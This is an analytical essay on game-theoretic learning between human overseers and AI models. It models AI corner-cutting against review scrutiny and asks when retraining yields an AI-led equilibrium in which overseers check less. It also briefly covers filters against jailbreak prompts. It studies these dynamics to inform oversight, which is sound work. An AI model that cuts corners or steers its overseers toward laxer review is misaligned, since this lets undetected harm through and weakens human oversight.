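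If the AI is much faster, the cycle disappears. Whenever the human checks a little more, the AI quickly cuts fewer corners, which removes the reason to check more. The pair therefore settles at s = a = 1/2. With corner-cutting at 1/2, the human's total cost is 0.5625 at a scrutiny of 1/2, but only 0.5 at either extreme. This point is neither a Nash equilibrium nor a leader-follower equilibrium. Chasnov notes that learners in games can end up at a local maximum of their own cost, even though every step they take is downhill.

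The relative speed of two learners can thus determine whether they settle. Vidyasagar gives another example, the actor-critic method in reinforcement learning, in which one part of a program chooses actions and another estimates how good they are. The combined system can be unstable when both parts learn at similar speeds but stable when one learns much faster than the other.

Borkar extends the theory to fast learners without a unique resting value, but the conclusion is weaker. At each moment the slow learner moves in one of a set of possible directions, and no general rule determines which one.

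### What the slower learner needs in order to lead

None of the learners so far has anticipated the other's reaction. Fiez and colleagues study a slow learner that does. Their follower takes noisy steps down its own partial gradient. Their leader takes steps that become ever smaller relative to the follower's, and descends its total gradient, which for single-number choices is

∂f₁/∂x₁ − (∂f₁/∂x₂) (∂²f₂/∂x₁∂x₂) / (∂²f₂/∂x₂²).

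To calculate the term after the minus sign, the leader needs to know or estimate the second derivatives of the follower's cost. In the scrutiny game, both of these derivatives are 1 for the AI's cost, so a human leader expects each unit of extra scrutiny to remove one unit of corner-cutting. The human's total gradient is then 2s − a − 1, and the resting point moves from the Nash equilibrium to the human-led outcome, with s = 2/3 and a = 1/3.

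The leader's formula assumes that the follower has already settled, and timescale separation justifies that assumption. Fiez and colleagues prove that, if the choices stay bounded, the pair converges with probability one under conditions much like Borkar's. The follower must have one stable response to each of the leader's choices, and the leader must have a stable resting point once the follower's response is included.

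Where the pair converges depends on the game. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, it converges to a leader-follower equilibrium. In other games, it can also converge to stable points that are not leader-follower equilibria. Fiez and colleagues can guarantee a leader-follower equilibrium in these games only if the pair starts close enough to a stable one. The scrutiny game is not zero-sum, but it avoids this problem because it has only one resting point under these updates.

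Fiez and colleagues also simulated two firms that choose how much of the same product to make. When both firms descended their partial gradients with equal step sizes, they settled at the Nash equilibrium, producing 30.67 and 33.67 units. When firm 1 instead used its total gradient and took smaller steps than firm 2, the firms settled at the leader-follower equilibrium, producing 46 and 26 units. According to the paper's formulas, leading raises firm 1's profit by an eighth and cuts firm 2's by about 40%.

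The two simulations differ in both speed and gradient, so comparing them can't show which difference gave Firm 1 its advantage. The equations show that it was the total gradient, because when both firms use partial gradients, their only resting point is the Nash equilibrium, whatever the ratio of their speeds. Firm 1's slower pace made its prediction of the follower's reaction accurate.

### Three meanings of "faster"

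A learner can be faster because it takes larger steps, as in these theorems, where both sides update equally often. It can also be faster because it updates more often, like an overseer who revises a habit every day while the model changes every month. Or it can train to convergence at each update, reaching its best response to the data it has.

If the steps are small, their size and frequency are nearly interchangeable. Ten small steps against a fixed opponent take a learner about as far as one step ten times as large. Fiez and colleagues therefore treat "unrolling", in which one neural network takes several training steps for each step of another, as a form of timescale separation. Large steps are not interchangeable in this way, because a learner that takes one big step may overshoot, while one that takes ten can change direction after each.

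Offline training mostly resembles training to convergence, because each release moves much of the way to the best response to the overseers' recorded behavior. When releases are months apart, the AI changes less often than its overseers do, but each of its changes may be much larger than theirs.

The standard theorems don't cover this case, because they require steps that shrink towards zero, and there is no reason to expect the fortieth release of a model to differ less from its predecessor than the fourth did. The theorems also describe what happens after an unlimited number of steps, while a model that a developer replaces four times a year changes only 40 times in a decade. Step size matters even in the scrutiny game, where small steps always lead to the Nash equilibrium. If each release moves fully to its best response and overseers then fully adapt, corner-cutting can alternate between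 0.3 and 0.7 forever.

Results for constant step sizes are more relevant, but Chasnov's condition rules out steps that are too large for the game, and when the data are noisy, learners with constant steps keep fluctuating around an equilibrium instead of settling on it. The theory fits frequent retraining, such as Cursor's five-hour cycle, better, provided each new version differs only slightly from the last.

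### A fast AI and slowly changing minds

The theorems also assume that the ratio of the two speeds tends to zero, but in practice it may stay roughly constant. Singular perturbation theory, which covers constant ratios, multiplies the fast variable's rate of change by a small number ε, so a smaller ε means a faster variable. It then estimates the error from treating that variable as settled.

Tikhonov's theorem applies when the fast variable has a stable resting value for each state of the slow variables and starts close enough to converge to it. The fast variable soon comes within a distance proportional to ε of that value. The slow variables then stay within a similar distance of the path they would follow if the fast variable were always at its resting value.

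*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) applies this theorem to the effect of AI on human thinking. The model does not include oversight, since nobody in it reviews the AI's work. It also has no Nash or leader-follower equilibrium, because neither side has a loss to minimize. It does show how the method works when the AI is the fast side, and what can go wrong on the slow side.

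The slow variables are fluid intelligence X, the ability to reason about new problems, and crystallised intelligence Y, which is accumulated knowledge. Without AI, each supports the other. The fast variable is machine capability Z, which follows

ε dZ/dt = Z(1 − Z/Z_max).

Z therefore grows quickly towards a ceiling, Z_max, which is the sum of weighted contributions from X and Y and an amount K₀ that doesn't depend on either. As Z rises relative to human ability, it strengthens or weakens both the links between reasoning and knowledge and each ability's tendency to return to its usual level. Jolakoski and colleagues choose the direction and maximum size of each effect.

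Machine capability, Z, has two resting values, zero and a ceiling, Z_max, but only the ceiling is stable. Tikhonov's theorem therefore applies whenever Z starts above zero. Z then tracks the ceiling, which moves as human abilities change, and setting Z = Z_max reduces the model from three equations to two.

One of the two ways the reduced model can lose its stable state is a saddle-node bifurcation, in which a stable and an unstable resting point meet and vanish. This happens if AI sufficiently weakens the contribution of reasoning to knowledge. In the main example, the two points meet when K₀ reaches 11.98, and above that value there is no resting point at which people retain any knowledge. Recovery from small disturbances slows as K₀ approaches this threshold, taking about 28 years when K₀ is 2 below it and 431 years when K₀ is 0.005 below it.

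The other is a Hopf bifurcation, in which a stable resting point gives way to a repeating cycle. It requires AI to reverse the effect of knowledge on reasoning, so that people who know more reason less, and to weaken the tendency of reasoning to return to its usual level. More reasoning then builds more knowledge, which reduces reasoning and so lets knowledge decline. One such cycle in the model lasts 31.5 years.

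These are possibilities within a model rather than forecasts. Jolakoski and colleagues varied the effects of AI instead of estimating them, because they know of no data that track people's abilities over many years of AI use. The cycle is especially hard to take literally because fluid intelligence falls as low as 8.6 on a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A search limited to smaller AI effects and scores between 40 and 140 found no cycles.

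Jolakoski and colleagues also warn that they analysed only the limit in which AI changes much faster than people, and they have not tested comparable speeds. In that case, people may adjust before machine capability reaches its ceiling, which could affect whether they ever reach the saddle-node. The threshold of 11.98 would stay the same, because ε does not affect where the resting points are, just as η and γ do not in the scrutiny game. But comparable speeds could change how people's abilities develop over time and the conditions under which cycles begin.

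## Why being slower is not enough to lead

A slow learner facing a fast one looks much like a leader. It makes a choice, the other side adapts, and only then does it choose again. It would be natural to conclude that the slower side ends up with the leader's outcome. In general it does not, for the following reasons:

1. A learner that follows its partial gradient stops moving only where that gradient is zero.
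2. As in the equations of the scrutiny game, changing the learners' speeds doesn't move the pair's resting points.
3. At a leader-follower equilibrium, the leader's total gradient is zero, but its partial gradient usually isn't.
4. A slow learner that follows its partial gradient therefore moves away from the leader-follower equilibrium, even if it starts there.

Every local Nash equilibrium is a resting point of this kind, as *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (2018) notes.

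Speed can still determine whether a resting point is stable. Chasnov, Calderone and colleagues (2020) show in *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games* that if each side chooses a single number, a stable Nash equilibrium stays stable at every ratio of speeds. The stability of other resting points can depend on the ratio. In the code review example where the first bit of checking takes the most effort, the point s = a = 1/2 is stable only if the AI adjusts at more than half the human's speed. When choices have many components, as a model's weights do, changing the speeds can destabilise even a Nash equilibrium, according to the companion paper of the same title and year. But changing the speeds never creates a new resting point at the leader-follower equilibrium.

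### A slow human and a fast AI

Suppose the AI in the scrutiny game adapts so fast that it always plays its best response, a = 1 − s. A slow human who reacts to the AI's current behaviour follows the partial gradient, s − a, which moves s towards a. With a = 1 − s, this gradient equals 2s − 1, so scrutiny settles at 1/2, the Nash level. An equally slow human who follows the total gradient, 3s − 2, settles at 2/3, the human-led level.

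The total gradient has an extra term, −(1 − s), because one more unit of scrutiny removes one unit of corner-cutting, which lowers the human's loss by 1 − s.

When a slow human raises scrutiny, the AI fully adapts before the human's next step. The human benefits from this reaction but may not credit it to the extra scrutiny. Suppose scrutiny and corner-cutting are both at 0.5, and the human raises scrutiny to 0.6. The human's cost rises from 0.375 to 0.380. The AI then reduces corner-cutting to 0.4, and the human's cost falls to 0.340. A human who compares the cost before and after will keep the higher scrutiny. A human who asks only how much checking the current work needs will find that 0.6 is too much for corner-cutting of 0.4, and will start to check less.

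Real people may well make the first kind of comparison. In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) found that people moved from the Nash equilibrium to the human-led equilibrium as the machine adapted faster. They note that this could not have happened if people had followed partial gradients.

### Seeing part of the reaction

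Between these two cases are learners who judge a change when the other side has only partly reacted. Let φ be the observed share of the reaction for a slow human, so that φ = 0 means judging a change before the AI has reacted at all, and φ = 1 means judging it after the AI has finished reacting. The gradient that this human follows is

s − a − φ(1 − s).

With a = 1 − s, this is zero when s = (1 + φ)(1 − s), so scrutiny settles at s = (1 + φ)/(2 + φ).

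Suppose the AI adapts slowly enough that the human is always at the best response, s = a. The AI's partial gradient, a − (1 − s), is then 2a − 1. Each extra unit of corner-cutting also raises scrutiny by one unit, which raises the AI's loss at rate a. If the AI's updates reflect a share ψ of that reaction, the gradient becomes 2a − 1 + ψa, and corner-cutting settles at a = 1/(2 + ψ).

| Observed share | Slow human: scrutiny | Undetected harm | Human's cost | Slow AI: corner-cutting | Undetected harm | AI's cost |
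|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.500 | 0.250 | −0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.160 | 0.340 | 0.400 | 0.240 | −0.160 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.111 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.222 | −0.167 |

Accounting for half of the other side's reaction gives either side 84% of the leader's gain, because costs are nearly flat near their minimum. Overestimating the reaction does little damage for the same reason. A human who overestimates it behaves as if φ were above 1, but still does better than at the Nash equilibrium unless the overestimate is more than fourfold. The exact numbers depend on the cost functions, but a rough idea of the other side's reaction is probably much better than none.

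An overseer can adapt slowly and still have a low observed share. For example, a manager who revises the review policy only once a year but judges each revision by its first day has a share near zero if the AI takes a week to adapt.

### Games in which slowness is enough

Ignoring the reaction makes no difference if the other side doesn't react, or if its reaction doesn't affect the learner's own cost.

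The second of these happens in zero-sum games, where the leader's cost is the follower's cost with the opposite sign. Once the follower has settled, it can't lower its own cost by a small change, so a small change in its choice has no effect on the leader's cost either. The same is true when both sides have the same cost. *Uncoupled Learning of Differential Stackelberg Equilibria with Commitments* (Loftin, Çelikok and colleagues, 2023) states that local Nash and leader-follower equilibria are equivalent in fully cooperative games.

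The belief that the slower side leads may come partly from work on zero-sum games. Fiez and colleagues describe an earlier method for training generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces fake data and another tries to detect it. The method gave the first network an advantage by making it the slower player. Other researchers later proved that partial-gradient learners with separated timescales can converge to the leader-follower equilibria of zero-sum games.

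Oversight rarely fits either description. In the scrutiny game, each side's objective includes a penalty that the other's doesn't. Training the AI on exactly the overseer's objective would remove the difference, but that objective would have to include the overseer's time.

### Offline training holds the overseer still

Offline training doesn't usually make an AI the leader, even though an AI replaced only every few months is often the slower side and the scrutiny game suggests that it would gain from leading. The logs used to train release 5 show how overseers behaved under release 4. However many changes to the weights training tests against those logs, the overseers' recorded decisions stay the same, so training follows the partial gradient and ψ = 0.

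Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), a group that included Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, introduced two definitions that capture the difference. Let R(θ′, θ) be the average loss of model θ′ on the data that arise when people use model θ. Then θ is

performatively stable if R(θ, θ) ≤ R(θ′, θ) for every θ′, and

performatively optimal if R(θ, θ) ≤ R(θ′, θ′) for every θ′.

A performatively stable model is the best one for the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. A performative optimum has the lowest loss when each model is measured after people have reacted to it. In the scrutiny game with overseers who fully adapt, the stable point is a = 1/2 and the optimum is a = 1/3.

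Retraining can find a stable model, but nothing in the process directs it toward the model that would perform best after people react to it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an echo chamber, because the data there never contradict the model. Data from one deployment generally don't show how another model would perform once people had reacted to it.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a forecast that affects the outcome it predicts. Without a forecast, one kind of coin lands heads 70% of the time and another kind 30%, but a more extreme forecast makes the actual probability somewhat more extreme. When this effect is moderate (ε = 0.2 in their formula), the stable model forecasts 75% for the first coin, and it lands heads 75% of the time. The optimal model forecasts 83%, and the coin lands heads 77% of the time. The optimal forecast is exaggerated, but it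 makes the coin more predictable, which lowers the average squared error from 0.188 to 0.183. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning from "steering", which reduces loss by changing the outcomes being predicted, and an AI that leads its overseers is steering them in this sense.

### How far apart the two points can be

Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between any performatively stable point and any performative optimum is at most

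2L_z ε/γ.

Here L_z is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data. The sensitivity, ε, is the most that the data can shift per unit of change in the model. The shift is the average distance that data points would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The constant γ is the minimum curvature of the loss as the model changes (not the AI's speed, as in the scrutiny game). The two points are therefore close together if people react weakly, if their reactions hardly affect the loss, or if the loss rises steeply away from its minimum.

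In the scrutiny game all three constants are 1, so the bound is 2, which is no help because corner-cutting can only vary between 0 and 1. The true distance is 1/6. If overseers reacted a twentieth as strongly, the bound would be a more useful 0.1. The theorem also requires the loss to have curvature of at least γ everywhere, and a large neural network's loss, as a function of its weights, does not. The theorem is therefore useful for identifying which factors matter, but it can't be used to certify that a retrained language model is close to optimal.

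A simpler setting shows how much performance can depend on the form of the reaction. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (Kabra and Patel, 2024) studies a model that predicts a number with squared error, where the prediction changes the data. If the prediction shifts only the data's average, and by less than the prediction itself changes, retraining reaches the optimum. If it also changes the data's spread, the stable model's loss exceeds the minimum by a fraction σ²/(1 − μ)² of that minimum, where μ and σ are the changes in the average and the spread per unit of change in the prediction. If both are 0.5, the stable model has twice the minimum loss.

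A stable point may not exist. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least 1/2 and 1 otherwise, so retraining makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 forever. The code reviewer who switches between skimming and careful reading can produce the same pattern. Even without a sudden switch, retraining can fail to settle if people react too strongly. The theorem guarantees convergence if ε is less than γ/β, where β measures how strongly changes in the data affect the loss's gradient. In the scrutiny game, ε equals γ/β, which is why corner-cutting could alternate between 0.3 and 0.7.

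Retraining more often doesn't turn a stable point into an optimum. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare deploying a new model after every data point with collecting many points and training offline before each deployment. The two schedules differ in how much data and how many deployments they need, but both converge to the same stable point under the same conditions.

The same limitation applies to safety systems that developers update against adaptive attackers. Zhu and Han (2026), in *Performative Scenario Optimization*, study a filter that blocks prompts designed to make a language model break its rules. Their procedure alternates between collecting the attacks that the current filter provokes and choosing the best filter for those attacks. If attackers react weakly enough to changes in the filter and the samples of attacks grow over time, the procedure converges with probability one to a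 filter that is the best choice for the attacks it provokes. A different filter might provoke attacks that are easier to block, but the procedure does not search for one.

### Two uses of "Nash"

Research on retraining sometimes uses "Nash equilibrium" for an outcome in which learners anticipate how the data will react to their models. In *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022) study several institutions whose models affect the same people, such as ride-hailing companies that set prices for passengers who shop around. They split each company's gradient into the effect of changing its model while the data stay fixed and the effect of the resulting change in the data. For every company, the first part is zero at a performatively stable equilibrium, and the sum of both parts is zero at what they call a Nash equilibrium.

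The name fits this setting because the companies are the only players and the passengers are part of the environment. Each company takes its competitors' choices as fixed but anticipates the passengers' reaction, so it is a leader with respect to the passengers.

In oversight, the overseer is a player, and at a Nash equilibrium the AI must take the overseer's choice as fixed. In this sense, a performatively stable model and overseers who best-respond to it form a Nash equilibrium. A performative optimum with such overseers is an AI-led equilibrium. If the overseers respond from habit instead, retraining still leaves the stable model unchanged, but the model and overseers are not necessarily at a Nash equilibrium.

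### Where the missing term can come from

According to *Coordinating Followers to Reach Better Equilibria* (2021), the main difficulty in calculating a leader's gradient is estimating how the followers' choices will change. This can be estimated in several ways, some of which do not require either side to reason about the other.

One method, from Loftin and colleagues, is a live experiment. The leader changes its choice slightly at random, keeps the new choice until the follower has had time to adapt, and uses the resulting payoff to decide which way to move. The leader doesn't need to know anything about the follower's payoff. They tested this on a two-firm game like that of Fiez and colleagues, with a follower that used its ordinary partial gradient. The firms converged to the leader-follower equilibrium, where the leader earned about 300, compared with 267 at the Nash equilibrium.

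An organisation could do something similar by raising scrutiny and holding it there until a model trained on the stricter reviews had been in use for a while. The practical difficulty is waiting long enough, because a small change in scrutiny produces a small difference in results, which even a slight delay in the AI's adjustment can hide. Loftin and colleagues prove convergence only if the follower's remaining error becomes negligible relative to the size of the leader's change. They also note that some followers slow down so much near their best response that they seem to have settled when they haven't. If each test takes a release cycle of several months, the mix of tasks and the reviewers may change before it ends.

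Choosing between released versions can have the same effect as an experiment. Suppose a developer has three versions of a model, with corner-cutting of 1/2, 0.4 and 1/3, and releases each to a different group of overseers whose scrutiny starts at 1/2. At first the versions' losses are −0.125, −0.120 and −0.111 (lower is better), so the version that cuts the most corners looks best. After the overseers adapt, the losses are −0.125, −0.160 and −0.167, and the order is reversed. A developer who keeps whichever version has the best long-run results therefore moves towards the AI-led outcome, even if the training of each version ignored the overseers' reaction and nobody intended to influence them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review systematic forms of this search, some of which reduce the number of models the developer has to release by using the data from each deployment to estimate how untried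 models would perform.

A third source is training against simulated overseers. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that a developer who can accurately simulate how people respond could train a nearly optimal model without deploying any intermediate ones. But the simulated overseers must change their scrutiny when the model changes, because a simulation that exactly copies last month's reviewers is no different from a log of their reviews. A simulation that adapts well would be hard to build from existing evidence, since Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has recorded how real data change in response to a range of deployed models.

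Even if a simulation perfectly predicts how overseers eventually behave, real overseers take time to adapt. In the scrutiny game, replacing a model at the Nash equilibrium with the AI-led one first raises the AI's cost from −0.125 to −0.111, so a developer who judged the release by its first week might withdraw it.

The last source is deliberate anticipation. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden describe the leader as having a conjecture about the follower's rule, and at a leader-follower equilibrium this conjecture matches what the follower does. A reviewer who knows that training rewards whatever passes review can predict, without trying lax reviews, that they will lead to more corner-cutting in a later release.

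Someone who anticipates the reaction can also build it into another learner's objective. Kabra and Patel show that adding the right penalty to retraining can move its resting point to the performative optimum, although calculating the penalty requires knowing how the data respond. In the scrutiny game, adding a²/2 to the AI's training loss adds a to its gradient, which is the missing term for ψ = 1. Training on logs alone would then settle at a = 1/3. Similarly, an employer who anticipates the AI's reaction could charge reviewers (1 − s)²/2 for what they leave unchecked. With a fast AI, reviewers who thought only about the current work would then settle at s = 2/3.

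### Habit and commitment

An overseer whose scrutiny barely changes for a year may have slow habits or may have committed to a policy. Chasnov, Calderone and colleagues define a myopic player as one who in effect believes it cannot influence the other side's future behaviour, and who reacts only to local information about its own cost. An overseer with slow habits is myopic in this sense. A committed overseer chooses its level of scrutiny based on how the AI will respond, and keeps to it even when the current work seems to need less. Formal models often make this commitment explicit. In *When the Correct Model Fails* (2025), for instance, the leader always announces its strategy before the follower responds.

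Suppose a habitual overseer and a committed one both start with scrutiny s = 2/3, facing a fast AI that responds by cutting corners at a level of 1/3. The committed overseer stays at 2/3. The habitual one finds fewer problems than expected and gradually relaxes. Its scrutiny changes at the rate η(1 − 2s), where η is the overseer's speed. If η is 0.1 per month, the distance from the Nash level of 1/2 halves about every three and a half months, so a researcher who observed this overseer for only a few weeks could easily mistake it for a leader.

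An overseer who is slow to change maintains low scrutiny, and the harm it lets through, for just as long as high scrutiny. Even an overseer who never changes isn't necessarily leading, because fixed scrutiny helps only if its level happens to be a good one. For example, constant scrutiny of 0.3 produces corner-cutting of 0.7 and a loss of 0.535 for the human, compared with 0.375 at the Nash equilibrium.

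One way to tell a committed overseer from a habitual one is to see what makes it change. If a developer stopped training on reviewers' rejections, a committed overseer would immediately have reason to check less, because strictness would no longer improve the next model. A habitual overseer would change only if the quality of the work changed.

The table below gives the outcomes of the scrutiny game when the faster side simply best-responds.

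| | Slower side reacts only to current behaviour | Slower side anticipates the full reaction |
|---|---|---|
| **AI faster, human slower** | Nash: scrutiny 1/2, corner-cutting 1/2, undetected harm 0.250 | Human-led: scrutiny 2/3, corner-cutting 1/3, undetected harm 0.111 |
| **Human faster, AI slower** | Nash: scrutiny 1/2, corner-cutting 1/2, undetected harm 0.250 | AI-led: scrutiny 1/3, corner-cutting 1/3, undetected harm 0.222 |

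## Choosing who leads by choosing how often to update

A developer can usually decide how often to replace a model, and therefore whether to be the faster or the slower side. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) treat this as a strategic choice and argue that the relative frequency of updates determines who leads. Their theorems assume that the slower side takes account of the other side's reaction, so they are consistent with the finding that a slow learner needs to do so.

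### Reactive and proactive decision-makers

Strategic classification is the study of models that classify people who can change the model's inputs. If a bank lends by credit score, for example, applicants may open extra credit cards to raise their scores. Research on the subject usually assumes that the decision-maker leads by deploying a model and that people immediately best-respond to it. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) still makes this assumption. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) also considers people who learn gradually, but the decision-maker still moves first.

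In Zrnic and colleagues' model, both sides learn. People reconsider their behaviour at fixed intervals. The decision-maker knows the length of these intervals and chooses its own. A proactive decision-maker updates less often than the people, and a reactive one updates more often. An epoch is one update by the slower side followed by τ updates by the faster side.

Zrnic and colleagues use a spam filter as their running example. If the filter stays in place for many months, spammers do best by writing emails that get past it. If it retrains every couple of hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the current filter hardly matters to them, and they do best by writing emails that will still get through after the filter has retrained on them. According to a study that Zrnic and colleagues cite, ride-hailing drivers have used a reactive algorithm in a similar way, sometimes going offline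 together, waiting for the apparent shortage to raise fares, and then returning.

### What the two convergence results assume

Let θ be the model, μ a summary of how people behave, and R(μ, θ) the people's loss. Both results assume that people are no-regret learners, meaning their average loss eventually becomes no worse than that of the best single choice. Which choice is best depends on who is faster. If the decision-maker is proactive, the best choice minimises R(μ, θ) for the current model; if the decision-maker is reactive, it minimises R(μ, θ_R(μ)), where θ_R(μ) is the model the decision-maker will adopt in response to μ. R(μ, θ_R(μ)) includes the decision-maker's whole reaction, so slow people who satisfy the assumption already have an observed share of 1.

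A proactive decision-maker doesn't know the people's loss, so it experiments with random changes, as the leader does in Loftin and colleagues' method, making one per epoch. Zrnic and colleagues assume that the decision-maker's loss after people react is convex, so it has no separate local minima, and that losses are bounded and don't change too abruptly. Under these assumptions, as τ grows without limit, the decision-maker's total excess loss over T epochs is at most proportional to √d T^(3/4), where d is the number of parameters in the model.

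The average excess loss per epoch therefore shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/4). Making this guarantee ten times tighter requires 10,000 times as many epochs, so it doesn't help a developer who releases four models a year, each with billions of weights. Such a developer could more realistically experiment with one or two settings, such as the size of a penalty for corner-cutting.

The requirement that τ grow without limit is also demanding. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) shows that a leader can't steer every no-regret learner to the leader-follower equilibrium through repeated play without knowing more about how each one learns.

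With that kind of knowledge, a constant epoch length can suffice. Suppose that people take small gradient steps of constant size, that their loss is steep whenever it is well above its minimum, and that their best response changes smoothly with the model. If they also start each epoch where they finished the last, each epoch removes a fixed fraction of their distance from the best response. The decision-maker's steps meanwhile become smaller, so the people keep up. The condition is

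τ > log κ / log(1/(1 − q)).

Here q is the minimum fraction of excess loss that each update removes, and κ is the ratio of the loss's greatest curvature to its guaranteed steepness. If κ is 10 and q is 9%, 25 updates per epoch are enough. Overseers who started from an arbitrary point in each epoch would add a similar error every time, and the errors would never average out. Those who carry their habits from one release to the next fit the favourable case better.

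A reactive decision-maker needs only a method that converges to its best response between the people's updates, as ordinary gradient descent often does. The theorem assumes that the people have a bounded range of choices and that their updates depend continuously on what has happened so far. As τ and then T grow without limit, both sides' average losses approach those of the people-led equilibrium. The theorem doesn't need the people's loss to be convex because it assumes they find the best choice. Without that assumption, a large τ would still make the decision-maker a follower, but the people might not get the leader's payoff.

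### An example in which both sides prefer the people to lead

Zrnic and colleagues apply their theory to linear regression, where people shift their features to raise the model's prediction. In the simplest version, a person has one feature x₀, with mean 0 and variance 1, which equals the true outcome. The person can add up to B = 2 to it. The model predicts θ(x₀ + μ), where μ is the amount added, and the average losses are

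decision-maker: (1 − θ)²/2 + μ²θ²/2

people: −μθ

The decision-maker's first term is the error from giving the feature too little weight, and the second is the error from manipulation.

If the decision-maker leads, the people use their whole budget whenever θ is positive, so μ = 2. The decision-maker's loss is then (1 − θ)²/2 + 2θ², which is lowest at θ = 0.2. If the people lead, the decision-maker responds with θ = 1/(1 + μ²). The people's loss is then −μ/(1 + μ²), which is lowest at μ = 1.

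| | Manipulation | Weight on the feature | Decision-maker's loss | People's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker leads | 2 | 0.2 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| People lead | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.50 |

The people use only half of their budget, which makes the feature reliable enough for the model to give it two and a half times as much weight, and both sides benefit. If the budget is 1 or less, people use all of it whoever leads, and the two outcomes are the same.

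The outcome in the table's first row is also the Nash equilibrium, because μ = 2 and θ = 0.2 are best responses to each other. Slow people who ignored the model's reaction would end up there too, since more manipulation always looks better to them as long as θ is positive. A reactive decision-maker would then gain nothing from its speed.

Seeing part of the reaction may not be enough either. If people observe a share φ of it, they settle at μ = 1/√(2φ − 1), capped at their budget of 2. With a share of 75%, their loss is −0.47, so they get most of the leader's gain. With 62.5% or less, they use their whole budget and gain nothing. In the scrutiny game, by contrast, seeing half of the reaction was enough to get 84% of the gain.

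Zrnic and colleagues also study logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no label, in a setting where only people whose true label is negative manipulate their features. They prove that neither side is worse off when the people lead. Their simulations used 100 data points and ran for 50,000 epochs with τ = 200. With a budget of 2, both sides did better when the people led if the chance of a positive label was 10% or 50%. The long-run gap vanished when that chance was 90% or the budget was 1, but over a finite number of epochs both sides generally still did better when the people led.

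In another set of simulations, with τ = 100, manipulation had a cost instead of a fixed limit. Both sides again did better when the people led, but the gap shrank as the cost rose and positive labels became more common. It disappeared when the cost was 20 times higher and the chance of a positive label was 90%. The slower side used the random-experiment method in all these simulations, so they don't show what happens when that side ignores the faster side's reaction.

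### From applicants to overseers

We can apply this to oversight by treating the developer as the decision-maker, the AI's behaviour as θ and the overseers' scrutiny as μ. A developer that releases a version every five hours is reactive, and one that releases every six months is usually proactive. If the slower side learns as the theorems assume, frequent releases lead to the human-led equilibrium and infrequent ones to the AI-led equilibrium.

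It isn't obvious whether a developer should want to lead or follow. In the regression example, both sides prefer the people to lead. In the scrutiny game, both sides do best when the AI leads, but undetected harm is lower when the human leads. A developer who wants to minimise that harm would release often and hope that overseers take the lead. Zrnic and colleagues studied preferences about who leads only in linear and logistic regression, and call for more general conditions.

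Overseers may also be able to choose how often they update. Zrnic and colleagues point out that if both sides want to lead, each may try to update more slowly than the other, possibly until they stop interacting. In the scrutiny game, this contest wouldn't arise, because the human does better by following.

### Do overseers know that the model will react?

People adapt to a learning algorithm when they know about it. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) had 750 people listen to songs on a custom music player. Participants who believed the algorithm learned mainly from likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average, while those who believed it learned mainly from listening time rated 6.4. Those who expected personal recommendations afterwards rated more songs and skipped faster, apparently giving up some enjoyment to train the algorithm. The songs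 were random throughout, so the differences came from what participants believed. Nearly half said they did something similar in daily life.

These participants had been told how the algorithm learned, and they expected to benefit personally within the session. An overseer's approval may instead affect a model that everyone uses months later, and the overseer may not know this. Some users quoted in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) think they collectively shape ChatGPT's behaviour. But *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) quotes a person who had "just found out" that using an email feature meant letting the provider train on all their emails.

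People may also change their behaviour because they know it will train an AI, without calculating what the AI will do. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the split. Treiman, Ho and Kool's *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024) found that players who knew their choices would train an AI changed their behaviour to teach it to make fair offers, even when they couldn't benefit. They kept behaving this way in a later session that didn't train an AI. Kool warns in WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024) that participants "may not really be thinking about the future consequences".

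*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reports a follow-up experiment that gave participants a financial reason to think ahead. Accepting unfair offers could increase both current and future rewards, but participants who were training an AI still rejected them. Some may have cared more about fairness than money. Even so, a developer can't assume that overseers who know about training will respond to it as a leader would.

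Overseers who don't know about training could still lead by patient trial and error with their level of scrutiny.

### How far ahead must an overseer look?

In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) calculates how much foresight users need to lead an algorithm that maximises engagement. The algorithm can recommend tempting content, which holds people's attention for longer, or content that some users find more rewarding. These users decide deliberately whether to engage, but impulse determines for how long. Engaging with the tempting content therefore makes the algorithm recommend more of it.

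Let r_a be the reward from the tempting content and r_b the higher reward from the other. In the difficult case, where other users' behaviour makes the algorithm favour the tempting content, a user has to refuse it to get anything else. Refusing costs r_a now and brings r_b instead of r_a from the next recommendation onwards. If each later reward counts γ times as much as the one before, refusing is worthwhile when γr_b exceeds r_a. Shirali expresses this as a minimum effective horizon:

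1/(1 − γ) > r_b/(r_b − r_a).

If the rewards are 8 and 10, the user's horizon must exceed 5 interactions. If they are 9.5 and 10, it must exceed 20, because a smaller improvement takes longer to make up for the same kind of sacrifice. Users with shorter horizons engage fully with the tempting content, so the algorithm's best strategy stays the same even though the users are formally the leaders.

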